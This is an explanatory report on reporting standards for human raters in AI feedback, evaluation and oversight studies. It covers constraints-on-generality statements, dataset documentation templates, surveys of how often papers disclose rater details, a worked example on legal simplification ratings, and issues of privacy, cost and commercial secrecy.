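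In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff (2026) recall their company's first test of simulated answers to common political questions. The simulated answers were within four points overall, but they were off by an average of 10 points for subgroups and by up to 30 for the smallest. A random sample of 16 people from a subgroup would also be off by about 10 points on average, on a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly divided. Recruiting 64 people would halve that error, but adding more simulated people would not reduce the model's bias.

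## What a study should report about its raters

Readers can reweight a study's raters, or work out its effective sample size, only if the researchers publish who the raters were and which ratings each gave. Several groups have written templates for reporting such details, most of which cover how researchers collected their data. Constraints-on-generality statements instead state whom the findings should apply to.

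### Constraints-on-generality statements

Psychology papers rarely name the population their conclusions apply to, so readers tend to assume the broadest one. To prevent this, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* that every empirical paper include a constraints-on-generality statement that names the target population and justifies the choice. A methods section usually says only where the participants came from, such as the students who volunteer for experiments at one university. In the statement, the researchers explain why they expect the result to hold for students elsewhere, or for all adults.

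The statement covers participants, materials, procedures and the historical moment. Researchers list the limits they know about and those that experts would suspect, even if nobody has tested them. They may base a claim of generality on direct evidence or on theory, but a claim based only on theory counts as not yet supported. They end by stating, in a stock sentence, that they know of nothing else the result depends on.

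In one of the paper's examples, bridge players predicted better results than they achieved, even though they remembered their past results accurately. Simons and colleagues expect the same of people who regularly play other games against the same opponents, but perhaps only if the game involves luck as well as skill. A direct replication would need bridge players ranging from near-novices to experts, playing in their usual sessions.

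These details matter most when a replication fails. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) points out that researchers often can't establish afterwards whether a new study was close enough to the original to count as a direct test. If a preference study names English-speaking adults who use chatbots at work as its target population, a study of such people in Nigeria is a fair test. The original researchers can't dismiss a different result by saying that their own raters were American.

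An early response, SORTEE's *Is overstatement of generality an Open Science issue?* (2017), notes that these statements usually reach beyond the population the researchers sampled. Its author leans towards reporting both what the sampling supports and what the researchers expect on other grounds. For InstructGPT, that would mean separating conclusions about similar contractors from any conclusions about OpenAI's customers.

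### Templates for describing raters

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed that anyone who publishes a language data set describe whose language it contains and who annotated it. The current template, in McMillan-Major and Bender's *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024), has 17 elements, including the annotators' demographics and the limitations of the data. Researchers who don't know something should say so.

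*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists 25 questions about crowdsourced annotation, covering the task, the choice of annotators, the platform, the analysis and the release of the data. In answering them, researchers explain which perspectives they sought or screened out, whether the pool includes the communities that a model trained on the data would affect, how much they paid, and how individual answers relate to the final labels.

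The same paper gives a hypothetical example of why the answers are useful. A team that wants people to label toxic tweets picks several that its own members consider unambiguously toxic, then excludes any annotator who disagrees. A reader who knows that the team selected annotators this way can expect those who remain to be stricter than the original pool.

The Human Evaluation Datasheet is a form for describing a single experiment in which people judge the output of a language system. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) uses multiple-choice questions where possible so that readers can compare experiments. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of the form's questions, including how the researchers selected the outputs, what training the evaluators received, what they saw on screen and how much statistical power the sample gave. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson,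 2024) revises the form to make answers clearer and more consistent.

Other templates come from conferences and from work on AI evaluation. Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues examined 171 crowdsourcing experiments and drew up a checklist in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (2021). In 2022, a group of leading language-technology conferences introduced the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist, which prompts authors to consider their data, annotation and ethics.

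A human baseline is people's performance on a test that developers also give to an AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also report what resources participants could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or infeasible and offer another point of comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a broader framework, adds safeguards for human participants and a pilot to calibrate baselines before the main test.

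These requirements also apply to oversight experiments. A judge who can search the web has a different task from one who can only read a debate, so readers can't compare their accuracy scores without knowing what each judge had access to.

### How much papers disclose

Two large surveys show how often researchers publish details about their raters. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent conference papers in which people judged long AI-generated texts. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They extracted the details with an AI model that had matched experts' agreed answers about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two experts matched each other.

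| Detail | Papers in Mei and colleagues | Tasks from 2022–2025 in Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 77% | 68% |
| Ratings per item | – | 63% |
| Items per rater | – | 25% |
| Kind of people recruited | – | 92% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% | – |
| Rules for who could take part | 14% | – |
| Pay | 29% | 32% (exact rate) |
| Instructions for raters | 52% | 40% |
| Age | – | 7% |
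| Gender | – | 8% |
| Standard errors or similar | 10% | – |

The two recruitment figures differ because the 92% includes papers that gave only a general description, such as "students" or "crowdworkers", while the 35% counts papers that gave the source or platform. Neither survey judged whether the information was adequate. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, so reporting in other papers could be worse.

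The typical paper in Mei and colleagues' sample met seven of their 20 criteria, although they expected most studies to meet 15 or 16. No paper in the sample used a power analysis to choose its sample size. Among papers that reported the number of raters, the median was three. With so few raters, even a complete demographic table can't support conclusions about a wider population.

For generalisation, the most damaging omission is probably the number of items per rater. Readers need it to calculate the design effect, but it is missing for three-quarters of recent tasks.

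Reporting has improved since 2018, but it's unclear how much the ACL checklist helped. The share of tasks with an exact pay rate rose from 18% in 2018–2021 to 32% in 2022–2025, and the share that gave annotators' ages rose from 1% to 7%. But overall reporting was already improving before 2022. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found at most a small jump that year, followed by slower progress than the earlier trend predicted. The checklist's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes at the conferences and an earlier checklist at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

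Throughout the period, researchers who evaluated models reported less about their annotators than researchers who built data sets did. This is worrying because model evaluations are often the main evidence that a new method works.

### A combined standard for feedback and oversight studies

The table below combines the most useful requirements for judging whether a finding generalises. The parts marked "added" are based on evidence about recruitment, task design and sampling rather than on the templates above.

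| What to report | Basis | Error that a reader could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Target population, and why the raters should represent it | Simons and colleagues | A claim about users that rests only on contractors |
| Recruitment source, entry rules and exclusions | Díaz and colleagues; Mei and colleagues. Added: numbers lost at each stage | Selection for agreement, or a result that depends on who dropped out |
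| Number of raters and labels per rater | Kunilovskaya and colleagues. Added: the busiest raters' share of labels | A large data set that reflects a few people's tastes |
| Ratings per item | Kunilovskaya and colleagues | A majority verdict that hides an even split |
| Full instructions and interface | Díaz and colleagues; Mei and colleagues. Added: how researchers generated the responses on offer | Leading questions or missing options |
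| Checks for AI-written answers, and results with and without flagged raters | Added | AI feedback presented as human feedback |
| Every individual rating, with a code for each rater | *Evaluating NLG systems* (2023) for individual ratings. Added: the codes | Repeated ratings that an analysis treated as independent |
| Margins of error | Mei and colleagues. Added: variation between both raters and items | False precision about new people or new prompts |
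| Weighted and unweighted results | Added | A conclusion that depends on the pool's make-up or on a few heavily weighted raters |
| Limits on generality | Simons and colleagues | A conclusion that goes beyond the people, tasks or settings tested |

Researchers need only give each rater a random code, such as R017, in place of a name or platform identifier. A data file could have one row for each rating, with the rater's code, the item, the order of the responses, the answer and the time taken. Readers could then count each person's labels, recalculate the margins of error and check whether the result holds without the rater who gave the most labels.

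Researchers who use a screening test should publish how many candidates took it and how many passed. "We recruited 40 skilled raters" could mean that 40 out of 42 candidates passed, or 40 out of 400. The 40 who passed out of 400 are much more likely to share unusual judgements.

Besides the resources available to judges, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers for human baselines, oversight studies should report how often the AI was right and what judges were told about its accuracy. They should also give the accuracy of the AI alone and of unassisted judges, and report assisted judges' results separately for right and wrong AI answers. Readers could then distinguish judges who catch errors from judges who copy a model that is usually right.

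### The standard applied to legal simplifications

In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could simplify insurance contracts without changing their legal meaning. Five law students scored 297 simplified French passages from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the scores and used the averages to train a model that predicts such judgements, much as developers train a reward model on preferences.

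The students first decided whether a simplification was accurate (7–10), somewhat imprecise (2–6) or clearly wrong (1). They then started from the top of that range and subtracted a point for each legal error, to a minimum of 1.

| Item in the standard | What the study reports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | The tool should help legal practitioners and lay readers | Whether practising lawyers would give the same scores |
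| Recruitment and exclusions | Five native French speakers from one law faculty | How typical they are of law students |
| Raters and labels per rater | Five raters, with 297 passages each | – |
| Ratings per item | Five | How a larger group would divide over each passage |
| Instructions and interface | Scoring rules, interface, 15 practice examples and two meetings | – |
| Checks for AI-written answers | None in the account of the method | Whether any student consulted a chatbot |
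| Individual ratings | The spread of scores for each student, labelled A to E | Whether a student would repeat the same score later |
| Margins of error | Measures of agreement between students | How much the averages would change with five other students |
| Weighted results | Every student counts equally | How common strict and lenient raters are in the target population |
| Limits on generality | All passages come from two property insurance forms | Whether the scores hold for other contracts |

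This is better documentation than most studies have, and Beauchemin and colleagues also completed a Human Evaluation Datasheet. Resolving most of the unknowns would take more raters or repeated ratings, not a longer description of the method.

The students disagreed a great deal. Their agreement on legal meaning was 0.10, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three often gave a 10, while the other two were stricter and more often gave a 1. Beauchemin and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the complexity of legal interpretation, but the disagreement still affects what their model learns.

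If the three lenient students give a passage 10 and the two strict ones give it 1, the average is 6.4. With two lenient students and three strict ones, the average would be 4.6, which falls in the "somewhat imprecise" range even though no student put it there. Five students are also too few to show reliably how common each type is. Even if the five were a random sample, strict raters could make up from about 5% to 85% of similar students.

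A constraints-on-generality statement for the study might read:

> The target population is French-speaking law students in Quebec who have practised with the same scoring guide. All five raters came from one faculty, and two were much stricter than the others, so average scores could change substantially with a different group. Practising lawyers may judge differently because they know more case law, and policyholders may misunderstand passages that the students found accurate. The raters scored GPT-4 Turbo's simplifications of short passages from two property insurance forms, and saw those passages without the rest of the contract. The study did not test other models, other areas of law or complete contracts. A direct replication should use the same guide and practice session with new students. There is no known reason to expect the results to depend on anything else about the raters, passages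 or setting.

### Cost

Researchers may object that all this takes too long, especially when they test a new model every few weeks. Shimorina and Belz (2022), who created the datasheet, say that completing it takes substantial work. Mei and colleagues accept that teams may reasonably put speed first, but want them to state what they have left out.

Much of this reporting takes less effort if researchers start early. According to *Preregistering NLP Research*, they can fill in most of the Human Evaluation Datasheet before they run the study. McMillan-Major and Bender likewise recommend drafting a data statement before collecting data, while the team still remembers the reasons for its decisions. Labelling software usually records who gave each rating, so counting labels per rater should take minutes.

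Mei and colleagues also show how much fits into one paragraph. In about 150 words, they describe who their own five annotators were, how they trained and how well they agreed. But the paragraph gives their agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, while the methods section gives 81%. The figures may come from different rounds of training. Readers could check this with a file of individual answers, so a short summary works best alongside the data.

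A team that can't meet the whole standard should start by reporting the target population, the exclusions and the number of labels per rater. These take a few sentences to describe and help readers detect some of the most serious errors.

### Privacy

Replacing names with codes doesn't make people anonymous. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) includes a table of the languages its crowdworkers spoke fluently. The percentages imply about 405 people, so each entry of 0.25% represents one person. One spoke Gaelic, one Romanian, and one had apparently withdrawn consent to share this information.

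That table alone is unlikely to identify anyone, but a file that linked each person's languages, age, country and ratings might. Two genders, six age bands, ten countries and four levels of education give 480 combinations, more than the number of crowdworkers. Many workers would be the only person with their combination, and anyone who recognised them could read all their answers.

Researchers can reduce the risk of identifying raters by publishing ratings and demographic data separately. A file of ratings with rater codes but no demographic data is enough to calculate the number of labels per rater and margins of error. Only reweighting and comparisons between groups need demographic data, which researchers can publish in broad categories or share under a confidentiality agreement. They should use new rater codes for each study and remove written comments that might reveal who a rater is.

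Raters also need to know how their data will be released before they agree to take part. Díaz and colleagues ask whether annotators knew how the researchers would share the data and whether they can withdraw their answers later. Kunilovskaya and colleagues add that demands for better reporting shouldn't push researchers to collect sensitive information they don't need. For example, researchers studying whether code runs correctly have little reason to record raters' politics.

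### Commercial secrecy

Competition and vendors' contracts may justify keeping prompts and ratings private, but they are weaker reasons for withholding the number of raters, the countries they live in or the share who passed a screening test. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend publishing a data set's documentation even when the data must stay private.

Companies also differ in what they consider safe to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none. If one company can publish a detail without obvious harm, its competitors need a specific reason to withhold it.

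If a company has good reason to keep individual ratings secret, it could let an independent auditor analyse them and publish only the results. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but they would learn whether a few people supplied most of the labels or whether one group's preferences reversed the overall result.

### Demographic categories across countries

Demographic categories that are useful in one country can be useless in another. American racial categories reveal little about raters in India, where religion, caste or first language may matter more. Even a university degree can indicate very different social positions in different countries.

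Letting people describe themselves avoids imposing foreign categories but makes the answers harder to compare. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce a description of 14 annotators, most of them Indonesian, who gave their ethnicity in their own words. The answers included Javanese, Gorontalo and Asian, and two people named the islands of Flores and Sumatra. No census has categories that match this mixture, and several answers came from only one person each.

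A study in several countries could ask everyone the same questions about age, first language and country of residence, which are fairly easy to compare, and adapt its questions about ethnicity or class to local usage. McMillan-Major and Bender advise consulting early with the communities involved about which categories are appropriate. Researchers who plan to weight their results should copy the wording of the census or survey that supplies the population figures, and publish the questions so readers can see what each category means.

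### Statements that become boilerplate

Authors can fill in every field of a form without telling readers anything useful. The data statement in *NatCS* (2023), a collection of customer-support conversations, describes its annotators as "male and female speakers from a variety of age ranges". This is almost the same sentence as the entry above it, which describes the speakers, and was apparently copied from there. Elsewhere, the paper mentions that the annotators had formal training in linguistics, which is far more informative.

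Authors can fill in a checklist without thinking about their study's limits because they complete it alone and, as Mei and colleagues note, reviewers rarely check the answers. The stock sentence that ends a constraints-on-generality statement could also let them avoid that thinking. If another team could paste the statement into its own paper unchanged, it is too generic.

A useful statement about how far findings generalise makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. "Our findings may not apply to all populations" is too vague to test. A team that trained a chatbot to give shorter answers could instead predict that the change will help people less if they use chatbots to learn a new subject, because they need more explanation. Reviewers could ask for the evidence behind this prediction, and other researchers could recruit such learners and test it.
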